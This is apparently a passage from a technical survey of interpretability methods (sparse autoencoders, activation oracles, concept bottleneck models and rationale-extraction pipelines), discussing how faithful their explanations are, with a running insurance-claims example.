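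A feature's label depends on when the feature is active. Both versions with a restricted decoder were free to learn this, but the version with a frozen encoder was not, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The labelling result is therefore stronger evidence that a good label reveals little about a feature's direction than that labels fit random patterns of activity as well as learned ones.

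### Tests that separate trained features from random ones

No direct rebuttal has settled the matter, but other work shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that trained and random versions all score near 0.5 on editing in two of the three places Korznikov and colleagues tested, so only the remaining layer is informative. It also cites a test by Makelov and colleagues in which researchers use a few features to control how a model completes sentences about two people. An autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

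Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether two training runs find features that do the same thing. He trained five autoencoders on the same layer of an image encoder, each from different random starting weights, and paired each feature with the one in another autoencoder that pointed in the most similar direction. He then removed each feature separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner, a pair passes when

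Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with both sums over the same set of images. A partner with the same effect at half the strength just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and autoencoder size. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions. This was expected, since removing an unrelated direction changes the output differently, but it shows that trained features recur far more often than they would by chance. The 12% figure matters more to an engineer, because in that setting most features she might name and switch off are specific to one training run of the autoencoder, and another run may have no equivalent.

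Checking whether features recur between training runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones when label scores do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could get high label scores but did not recur.

But beating a random direction is a weak test. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used features from 15 autoencoders to change a model's output. All 15 did better than a random direction of the same length, but only two did better than a much simpler direction, the average state of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Results from autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point could be 18.4 percentage points apart, so a result from a single autoencoder may depend heavily on chance.

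The benchmarks also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Label scores were fairly stable when Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder. Differences above about 0.016 counted as reliable, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is only just large enough. But label scores failed to separate similar autoencoders once he accounted for variation between training runs.

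The token at which researchers measure a feature's effect can change the result. They usually switch the feature off at the token where it is most active, but Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the autoencoder determines which token that is. He trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that each feature had a counterpart in the others. In Gemma 2, any two of them chose the same token for only 13.9% of features. Disagreement between the autoencoders about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects when each used its own tokens, but for no detectable share when all used the same tokens. In a second model, using the same tokens reduced this share from 11.9% to 2.4%.

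An engineer therefore needs more than a good description of a "sudden event" feature to claim that it led to the label "escape of water". She would have to switch the feature off at a stated token, record the change in the label's probability, and compare that change with the effect of a simple direction of the same length. If a second autoencoder contains a feature with the same effect, she has some reason to treat the feature as part of the language model.

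### Descriptions in sentences

A feature label is a few words long and stays the same for every input. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal states and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each token of the original text. The researcher inserts the internal vector for each token at its placeholder, and the oracle answers without access to the text.

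Training an activation oracle takes fairly little computing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples for models including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Training the oracle for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Researchers can then apply an oracle to fine-tuned versions of the original model without retraining the oracle. But using one requires access to the model's internal states, so an insurer that reaches its language model only through a supplier's interface cannot do so.

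Suppose the engineer gives the oracle the states from the policyholder's letter and asks what damage the letter describes. The oracle correctly answers "water damage from a burst pipe", but it could have done so without using much information from the states. If 75 of 100 test letters concern burst pipes, an oracle that always gives this answer is right 75 times, and a score of 78 would be only slightly better. A question such as "Does the letter mention a burst pipe?" also suggests its own answer.

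To test whether the oracle's answer depends on the states, she can keep the question fixed and change the states. She can use the states from the edited letter, in which the pipe "had been dripping for months", and check whether the answer changes to a slow leak. She can also insert the states from an unrelated letter about theft. If the oracle still describes a burst pipe, its answer came from the question or from what such letters usually contain. This test works best with questions that have a definite answer, because a vague description would fit both letters.

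*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that researchers who tested published oracles on safety tasks found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. An accuracy figure that excludes these answers measures only how often the oracle is right when its answer is specific enough to check.

Asking the oracle how sure it is helps little. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites work in which a model's stated confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct, while a linear probe on its internal states could predict this. Another approach is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if most samples agree on it. This filters out wild guesses, but it doesn't catch an oracle that falls back on the typical claim, because that oracle will give the same wrong answer every time.

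An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between a concept's presence in a state and the oracle's ability to describe it, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If the oracle never mentions the writer's age, a probe may still detect it in the state.

Like a probe, even a correct and specific description shows only that information is present in the states. An oracle's description could be correct that the states contain the word "weekend" even if the label did not depend on it. To test whether it did, the engineer would have to remove that information from the states, run the language model again, and see whether the label changes.

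## Named concepts as the link between two models

Engineers use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles to look for meaning in vectors that a model already produces. With a concept bottleneck, they instead start from a list of concepts that people understand, and the system has to make its prediction from scores for those concepts. Users can then read and correct the scores that link the two models. But a score named "mould" may measure something other than mould, and much of the research from 2026 deals with this problem.

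### From a photo to a label

Suppose the policyholder also sends a photo of her kitchen, and the insurer wants to know whether the damage looks sudden. A frozen image encoder turns the photo x into a vector f(x). A table of weights, W_c, with one row per concept, turns the vector into concept scores, c = W_c f(x). A linear classifier with weights W_f then combines the scores. For the label "escape of water", the calculation might look like this:

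| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Broken pipe | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Mould | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The contributions add up to −0.1. If a negative total means "slow leak", the system outputs that label, and the table shows that the mould score made the total negative. A claims handler looks at the photo and sees that the supposed mould is dark grout between the tiles. She changes the mould score to −0.5, a typical value for a photo without mould. Its contribution becomes 1.0, the total rises to 2.9, and the label changes to "escape of water".

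*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that such interventions can also give a model new information. For example, a radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to express by editing pixels.

The original concept bottleneck models, from 2020, learned their scores from images that people had labelled with concepts, which is expensive. CLIP and similar models make this labelling unnecessary. Their developers train an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. An engineer can therefore embed the word "mould" and measure its similarity to the photo. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, calculate the score as

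c = (E_text(concept) · E_img(x) − μ) / σ,

where E_text and E_img are the two encoders, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the training images. If the photo's similarity to "mould" is 0.26, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is 1.0.

A language model can also supply the list of concepts by naming typical features of each category. To use an encoder that has no matching text encoder, the engineer can train W_c to imitate CLIP's scores. None of these steps requires anyone to look at an image, so nobody checks whether photos with a high mould score show mould.

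### How two linear steps become one

In the example, the classifier computes W_f c, and c is W_c f(x). The whole calculation after the encoder is therefore

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c.

A single table of weights, W, would give the same outputs without any concepts. Training adjusts W_f to make the labels accurate, and can often reach the best W regardless of what the rows of W_c are supposed to mean.

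Suppose the vector has only two numbers, f₁ and f₂, and the most accurate classifier computes 2f₁ + f₂. The engineer replaces her concepts with "jurisprudence" and "fifth", whose scores happen to be f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. The classifier can give them weights of 1.5 and 0.5:

1.5(f₁ + f₂) + 0.5(f₁ − f₂) = 2f₁ + f₂.

The system is exactly as accurate as one that uses the vector directly. In general, W_f can undo W_c completely if W_c has as many independent rows as the vector has numbers. The solution is W_f = W W_c⁺, where the pseudo-inverse W_c⁺ is a table of weights that reverses W_c.

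With fewer concepts, the classifier can use only the directions they supply. If "jurisprudence" is the only concept, the classifier can compute multiples of f₁ + f₂ but not 2f₁ + f₂. Sparsity, or allowing each label only a few non-zero weights, has a similar effect. If each label may use only one of the two concepts, the classifier again cannot compute 2f₁ + f₂. High accuracy is therefore better evidence that the concepts are relevant when the list is short and the classifier is sparse. A long list weakens the effect of sparsity because, among many meaningless concepts, a few will fit almost any label by chance.

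Tapli and colleagues tested linear models on ImageNet100, a set of photos in 100 categories. Accuracy stayed above 85% when they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. A classifier trained directly on the encoder's vectors reached 91.3%. The training objective penalised large and non-zero weights in W_f, but this mild pressure towards sparsity apparently did not prevent irrelevant concepts from producing high accuracy.

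The classifier does use the score for "hboxpfschan", since setting it to zero would change the output by exactly its stated contribution. Their conclusion that these models ignore the concept layer is therefore too strong. The explanation is causally faithful in Madsen and colleagues' sense but fails semantically, because the name does not describe what the score encodes. The collapse proves that we cannot use accuracy to tell sensible concepts from nonsense, but sensible concepts may still have correct scores.

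To address this, Tapli and colleagues calculate the concept scores with two layers of weights separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The steps after the encoder then no longer reduce to one table of weights. This version reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts and roughly 25 percentage points less with random strings. It must therefore still have classified about 60% of the photos correctly using random strings, where guessing would give 1%. The ReLU makes accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but a lot of unnamed information still gets through.

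They also propose a check that engineers can run before training. It converts an image's 100 highest concept scores into shares p that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is low if a few concepts dominate and reaches 4.61 if all the shares are equal. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller for bird photos, where the entropy was 4.31 for attributes chosen by people and 4.49 for Roman law. The check measures how concentrated the scores are, not whether they are correct, so a model that confidently mistook dark grout for mould would do well on it.

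### Why random scores keep the information

A classifier can recover a vector from far fewer scores than the vector has numbers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this with the observation that an encoder's vectors tend to vary in relatively few ways. In the simplest case, a vector has d numbers but is always a combination of m fixed directions, so f(x) = Uz, where U holds the directions and z the m amounts. If P is a table of random weights for K concepts and K is at least m, the classifier can reconstruct the vector from the scores c = P f(x):

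f(x) = U (PU)⁺ c.

If vectors of 768 numbers vary in only 50 directions, 50 random scores are enough. They are still enough after a reversible function such as tanh squeezes every score into the range from −1 to 1, as long as the classifier is flexible enough to reverse it. A non-linear step therefore does not guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. Real vectors do not fit this simple case exactly, but a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, supports a similar conclusion for vectors near a low-dimensional curved surface.

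On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of random concepts. Models with concepts from commonly used sources did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. The researchers therefore assess the concept scores directly, and call the step from vectors to scores "faithful" if the scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images the system will process. This tests whether the names are right, which is closer to testing semantic faithfulness than to testing what an output depended on.

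### How a score comes to measure the wrong thing

One cause is a shift between datasets. An engineer might learn the concept "striped" from photos of fabric and apply it to photos of birds, where stripes produce quite different vectors. To estimate the risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is

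2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. A theoretical bound on the error of the concept scores adds half of this distance to the error on the original images. The estimate is practical because it needs no concept labels for the new images. It correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors, though this was measured across four sets of artificial images.

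Systematic errors in machine-made labels are another cause. Suppose a vision model labels photos for the concept "burst pipe". If it adds the label to some photos at random, the errors largely cancel out in training. If it adds the label whenever it detects water, the concept score will learn to detect water. Training is unaffected by the errors if

E[(c̃ − c*) f(x)] = 0,

where c̃ is the machine's label, c* is the true one, and E is the average over all images. The condition holds if the labels are right, or if the errors have no relation to the numbers in the encoder's vectors. The researchers accordingly measure both the size of the errors and their correlation with those numbers. An engineer needs some correctly labelled images for this.

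The main tests used Elements, a set of artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. For each model, the tests compared two classifiers. One learned to predict the label from the model's concept scores. The other applied the correct rule to those scores, for example that a red, striped square belongs to a particular one of the 36 classes. This second classifier can succeed only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

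| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Labels correct, learned classifier | Labels correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
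| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever the scores encode. The last row also shows that the share of correct concepts can mislead. Grounding DINO, a model that finds named objects in pictures, rarely detected the concepts in these images, but it was still right most of the time because most concepts are absent from any one image.

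Schmalwasser and colleagues' measures also need careful interpretation. Grounding DINO's errors had the lowest average correlation with the encoder's numbers (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so they call it the preferred labeller by this criterion. Yet the model trained on its labels did worst with the correct rule. That model also used a different training method, so its result may not be due to the labels alone, but the correlation is not enough on its own to choose a labeller. Another measure compares the direction of each learned concept with a reference direction. The model with 25% random errors scored only 0.02 out of 1 on it, although 98% of its concepts were correct.

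### Leakage

Even a score that detects its concept well can leak other information, as the "sports" variable did with gender. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example with four groups of points on a plane. The concept says whether a point lies above or below a line, and the label alternates between the groups. In a simplified version, the concept score depends only on a point's height:

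| Group | Height | True concept | Concept score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The true concept does not help predict the label, since each value occurs equally often with both labels. But the score also shows how far a point is from the line, which identifies the group. In the experiment, a classifier that used the scores got 86% of the labels right. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced this to 50%.

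They also reproduced a stranger case, in which a model has only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4" and must classify other handwritten digits as odd or even. It classified 67% of the digits correctly with unrounded scores and about half with rounded ones.

Rounding hides how sure the model is. The proposed solution is to run the concept model many times with random parts switched off, round the scores each time, and average the results. On points whose concept was ambiguous for one of the two labels, this raised accuracy from 52% with ordinary rounding to 95%. On the four groups, accuracy stayed at 50%.

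Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure of leakage based on mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For concept i,

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true one, y the label, and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. If that uncertainty is 1 bit, and the true concept reveals 0.3 bits but the predicted score reveals 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. A similar formula measures what a score reveals about other concepts.

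f-CBM makes predictions from text, or from text and images together. Its training penalises the square of the difference between the two amounts of information. f-CBM also replaces the linear classifier, because training with too simple a classifier tends to push extra information into the concept scores. The new classifier learns a separate curve for each concept, so a high score can have a less than proportional effect. In one example, early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated articles about food, music and technology from each other, although none of these subjects has much to do with athletics. Later, the scores for the three subjects had nearly merged.

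On news articles with photos, f-CBM had an average leakage of 0.005, compared with 0.38 for CT-CBM, a rival method. It classified 97.7% of the articles correctly, against 98.5% for a model without a bottleneck. The gap in accuracy was much larger for photos and descriptions of 15 bird species, where f-CBM classified 79.3% correctly and the model without a bottleneck 91.3%. The claim that f-CBM systematically matches such models therefore doesn't hold for birds.

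Moreau and colleagues also replaced predicted concept scores with the true ones. This should improve a classifier's accuracy if it relies on the concepts, but it may remove leaked information that the classifier was using instead. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only one of four models that improved consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts, and CT-CBM got worse.

For the news articles, however, the "true" scores are similarity scores from a larger CLIP model and a text encoder. If those scores confuse burst pipes with water, a model can reproduce the confusion and still have no leakage by this measure. The measure is also computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss information about the label that appears only when the classifier combines several scores.

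### An audit on photos of birds

Most visual concept bottlenecks have been tested on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first examined the concept labels. Annotators had marked attributes such as "curved beak" photo by photo, but most later work gives every photo of a species the same labels for 112 concepts, decided by majority vote. The two kinds of label agree in only about 82% of cases, so a model that reports what is visible in each photo should match the species labels at about that rate. Common models match them about 95% of the time, so they must be inferring some concepts from the species.

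The researchers then trained classifiers on only the annotators' labels for each photo. The best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy, whereas common concept bottlenecks exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict upper limit, because a single person annotated each photo and a yes-or-no label loses detail that a score can legitimately carry. But the gap is large enough to ask where the bottlenecks' additional accuracy comes from.

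A concept embedding model shows the user one score per concept but gives its classifier a longer vector for each, so some information reaches the classifier without appearing in the scores. When all photos of a species shared the same concept labels, such a model identified 76.9% of the birds correctly, while a classifier that received only the visible scores identified 69.7%. With separate labels for each photo, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. An explanation that lists only the scores therefore leaves out part of what the model's predictions depended on.

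More of the additional accuracy is in the scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photo each score could draw on and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| Part of the photo available to each score | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photo | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
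| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

They attribute most of the drop from 72% to 43% to the loss of context beyond a small patch. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, since a small patch may not show a bird's shape or wing pattern, and concept accuracy falls too. They accept that the experiment does not separate the causes exactly. Training the concepts and the species together provides clearer evidence of leakage. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, this raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the share of correct concepts from 90.4% to 70.6%.

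Small patches also show where each score comes from. In the model with shared species labels, the strongest evidence for concepts about the head lay near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest evidence for concepts about the body lay near the right part in only 18%. The model often used the head instead, because the head identifies the species and the species determines the whole list of concepts. With labels for each photo, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

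When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the bird, this model's scores fell by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. A concept embedding model's scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The two falls are not directly comparable because the scales and the models' encoders differ. But the second model's scores hardly reflected the loss of evidence, even though that loss often changed its prediction.

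This also affects corrections. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the classifier learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a user corrects the score to match the beak, the classifier still uses it as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, so this problem remains hypothetical.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model restricted to the listed concepts cannot use any other information. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", the model will have trouble classifying reptiles even though their scales are clearly visible. The insurer would have the same problem if its list had no concept for burn marks.

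He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part of the representation, R, must contain what the concepts C miss about the label Y:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where X is the input and each side measures information about the label beyond what the concepts already reveal. And the information about each named concept must sit in the part that a user changes when she corrects it, so that the correction neither misses its target nor destroys other information.

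To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the error in the label when all concepts have their true values. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concept scores identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections. Without the extra term, a similar leaky model barely responded to corrections. These results show that leakage does not always make a model impossible to correct.

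He also compared the five largest weights that each classifier uses for a species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the two models, almost as many as between two training runs of the non-leaky model (4.45). This is good evidence that both models rely heavily on the same concepts, but it does not show that the concepts account for most of the output, because many small contributions can add up. For example, if five named concepts contributed 1.0 each and 500 unnamed numbers contributed 0.02 each, the concepts would add 5 to a score and the unnamed numbers would add 10.

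Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a non-leaky model can only partially explain its outputs, so users may as well have the more accurate leaky model. But a non-leaky model's explanation can cover everything its classifier used, even if the model is wrong more often. A leaky model's explanation has to state how much of the output came from unnamed information. Saralajew and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that leakage can be harmless but want researchers to find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

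### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs, reports its unnamed information separately. Madsen and colleagues placed a concept layer between the main network and the last step, which calculates a score for every token that could fill a masked position. The layer splits the network's vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the active named concepts, each with its own direction in the model. The sum u does the same for a much larger number of concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is the residual, whatever the other two leave over. The last step is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

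ℓ = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y,

where W_y holds the weights for that token. If an output has a score of 5.0, the named concepts might contribute 2.6, the unnamed ones 1.6 and the residual 0.8. A person reading the explanation would then have names for 52% of the score.

The sum is always exact because the residual makes up any difference, so it would be exact even if the concepts were random strings. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, the developers drop it at random during training. To test a concept's contribution, an engineer has to switch the concept off and keep the residual fixed. If the model recalculated the residual, the new value would make up for the missing concept and the output would stay the same.

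The names come from Atlas, a system the company built because no suitable list of concepts existed. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens of text. In a blind test, people rated how well a name fitted a group of characteristic words. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for human-written names and between 2.08 and 2.72 for deliberately wrong alternatives.

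This is evidence that the names make sense for those words, but not that each score in the trained model responds only to its concept. The labels are machine-made, so they can contain systematic errors. They also apply to whole passages, of around 150 tokens in web text, so the model has to infer where in the passage a concept occurs. With similarly coarse labels, the bird models learned to predict features of the body from the head. A language model could likewise learn to detect "sudden event" from other words that often occur in the same passages.

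According to its developers, Steerling-8B's concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters and would account for less than 1% in the largest models. They trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

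The other models had more training and different data, so that gap does not measure how much the concept layer reduces performance. The company's experiments with smaller models are more informative because they compare models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of compute. Madsen and colleagues found a small performance loss that stayed constant with scale, and larger models relied more on concepts and less on the residual. All these figures come from the company that sells the model.

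Even if the named concepts had a large share, much of the computation would remain unexplained. The layer comes after the main network, so it shows that "sudden event" raised an output's score but not what in the letter activated "sudden event". To find out, the engineer would have to mask "burst" and "weekend" in turn and check which masking lowers the concept's score.

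## Passing on an extract or a program

A concept score can carry information that its name does not describe. Some pipelines therefore connect two stages with something people can read directly, such as a few words of the input, a written reason or a program. The second stage receives nothing else, so developers often call these pipelines "faithful by construction".

If x is the input, g the first stage and p the second, then

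z = g(x) and ŷ = p(z),

where z is the link and ŷ the output. Two letters that produce the same z always get the same label, so nothing in a letter can affect the label without first changing z. That much is guaranteed. But every word of the letter can influence z, and the design does not explain how.

### Selecting words, then predicting

In the claims pipeline, a selector could pick "pipe" and "burst" from the letter, and a predictor that receives only these two words could choose the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both models together, without telling the selector which words to pick. Training minimised

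‖p(z) − y‖² + λ₁ · (selected words) + λ₂ · (switches),

where y is the correct output and a switch is a change from selected to unselected words or back. The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second short extracts, and the third whole phrases. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice with no derivative, so the training procedure samples many selections and makes the successful ones more likely.

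They tested this on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for words selected by attention weights. This shows that the selected words were on topic, but not what the predictor learned from them.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found that training an extractor and a classifier jointly was unstable, and proposed FRESH, which trains the models separately. An ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts. Attribution scores from its gradients or attention weights then determine which words to keep, and a new classifier learns the task from these extracts alone. The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the claim of faithfulness concerns only the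 second.

The table gives the best F1 score of each method, a measure of accuracy that takes both missed and false detections into account.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
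| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH often performs nearly as well as the full-text classifier, but a good score may be weak evidence that it selected the right text. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge long film reviews from extracts. The readers were right 92% of the time with FRESH's continuous extracts and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length.

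The claim about faithfulness recurs in later work. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". Jain and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a particular extract or how the second classifier uses it.

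### How a selection can signal the answer

Suppose there are 100 hotel reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, and each contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector classifies 45 of each group correctly. It passes on a comma if it classes the review as positive and a full stop if it classes it as negative. Of the 50 commas that reach the predictor, 45 come from positive reviews. The predictor therefore learns to label a comma "positive" and a full stop "negative", which makes the pipeline right 90% of the time.

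The predictor's output depended only on the extract, as promised. But every review contains a comma, so the presence of one isn't evidence of anything. All the information is in the selector's choice of what to extract, and a reader who sees "," as the explanation learns nothing about the review.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that passes on the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. Another selector classifies the text itself, then passes on the three words that best fit the label it chose. A reader would find the second selector's extracts convincing, although an unexplained classifier had already decided the answer.

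This can happen by accident, because nothing in the training objective refers to what the words mean. If the selector picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns the pattern, and the selector can then lower its error by following it more consistently. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a jointly trained selector that passed on only "." from a beer review with a positive rating for appearance, and the predictor gave the right answer. They say they chose this example for its clarity, so it does not indicate how common such cases are.

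The preference for short extracts makes the problem worse. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as classes, the optimal jointly trained selector passes on at most one feature, because the choice of feature is enough to encode the class. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that selections degenerate more severely with the pre-trained encoder BERT than with an older type of network, and attributes this to stronger correlations between BERT's representations of different parts of a text.

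### Experiments that detect hidden signals

Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a pipeline's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On long film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54% for FRESH, where guessing would give 50%. On news topics with four classes, it reached 41% and 35%. However, FRESH did not leak less on every dataset. Positions can also predict decisions for innocent reasons, for instance if people tend to put praise at the start of a review and complaints at the end. As with a probe, the classifier's success does not show that the predictor uses the positions.

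Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis, provides stronger evidence. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim, which is practically impossible without the claim. Holvoet penalised the selector for including any words of the claim, so an honest pipeline should have failed. These are the results on validation data when the selector kept 10% of the input:

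| Classifier | What it receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full inputs | Claim and text | 93% |
| Trained without claims | Text only | 53% |
| Predictor trained with the selector | Extract without the claim | 82% |
| Trained on full inputs | The same extract | 49% |

Holvoet defines a pipeline's unfaithfulness as the accuracy of its own predictor minus that of an independent one on the same extracts, here 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33. Part of that gap could arise because short extracts are out-of-distribution inputs for a classifier trained on full texts. The comparison with the second row avoids this problem. A classifier trained on the whole text without the claim reached only 53%, so the pipeline's predictor must have received information about the claim through the choice of which words to extract.

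One extract consisted of little more than "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", with "papua" repeated several times. The predictor correctly concluded from it that the text supported the claim. Holvoet looked for the code behind such extracts but could not find it.

The penalty forced the selector to leave out the claim, but some selectors left out almost all of it even without the penalty. In 14 training runs without the penalty, the selectors included between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some pipelines whose selectors included only 2% to 4% still reached about 76% accuracy on test data. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of such a pipeline could easily miss that its selector had left out most of the claim.

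### Training against hidden signals

Holvoet also used the independent classifier to reduce the signalling, by adding a training term that penalised the squared difference between the classifier's scores and those of the pipeline's predictor on the same extract. Average unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when the selector kept 10% of the input, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when it kept 20%. The most accurate pipelines lost little or no accuracy.

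Liu and colleagues train a second selector, the "attacker", to pick extracts that the predictor will misclassify. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pass on a full stop from a negative one. The predictor then learns to give both classes a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's extracts. The original selector can no longer use a full stop to signal the class, so it has to find better evidence.

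The attacker usually succeeded on beer reviews without this correction, but only about 50% of the time with it. The selected words also overlapped more with the words that people had marked, with the F1 score rising from 49% to 58% in one case. That overlap measures plausibility, though. A successful attack also does not always reveal a code. If a beer review praises the colour and complains about the foam, the attacker could change the prediction by selecting the real complaint.

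### Signals that an independent classifier also understands

An independent classifier can expose a private code, because it never learned the code, but it cannot expose a selector that bases its choice on one word and passes on another whose ordinary meaning fits that choice. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "dominant selector". In their example, a film review mentions Iran and also contains the word "disappointed". The selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but passes on "disappointed", which any competent classifier will also label negative.

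The same could happen with the policyholder's letter. A selector might favour the label "escape of water" because of the word "weekend" and then pass on "burst". If she had written "on Tuesday" instead, it might have passed on "ruined" and the label might have changed. "Weekend" would then have determined the outcome without appearing in the explanation. FRESH can fail this way too. Its two classifiers are trained separately, so they can't adapt to each other, but the first has still read the whole letter and learned to predict the label.

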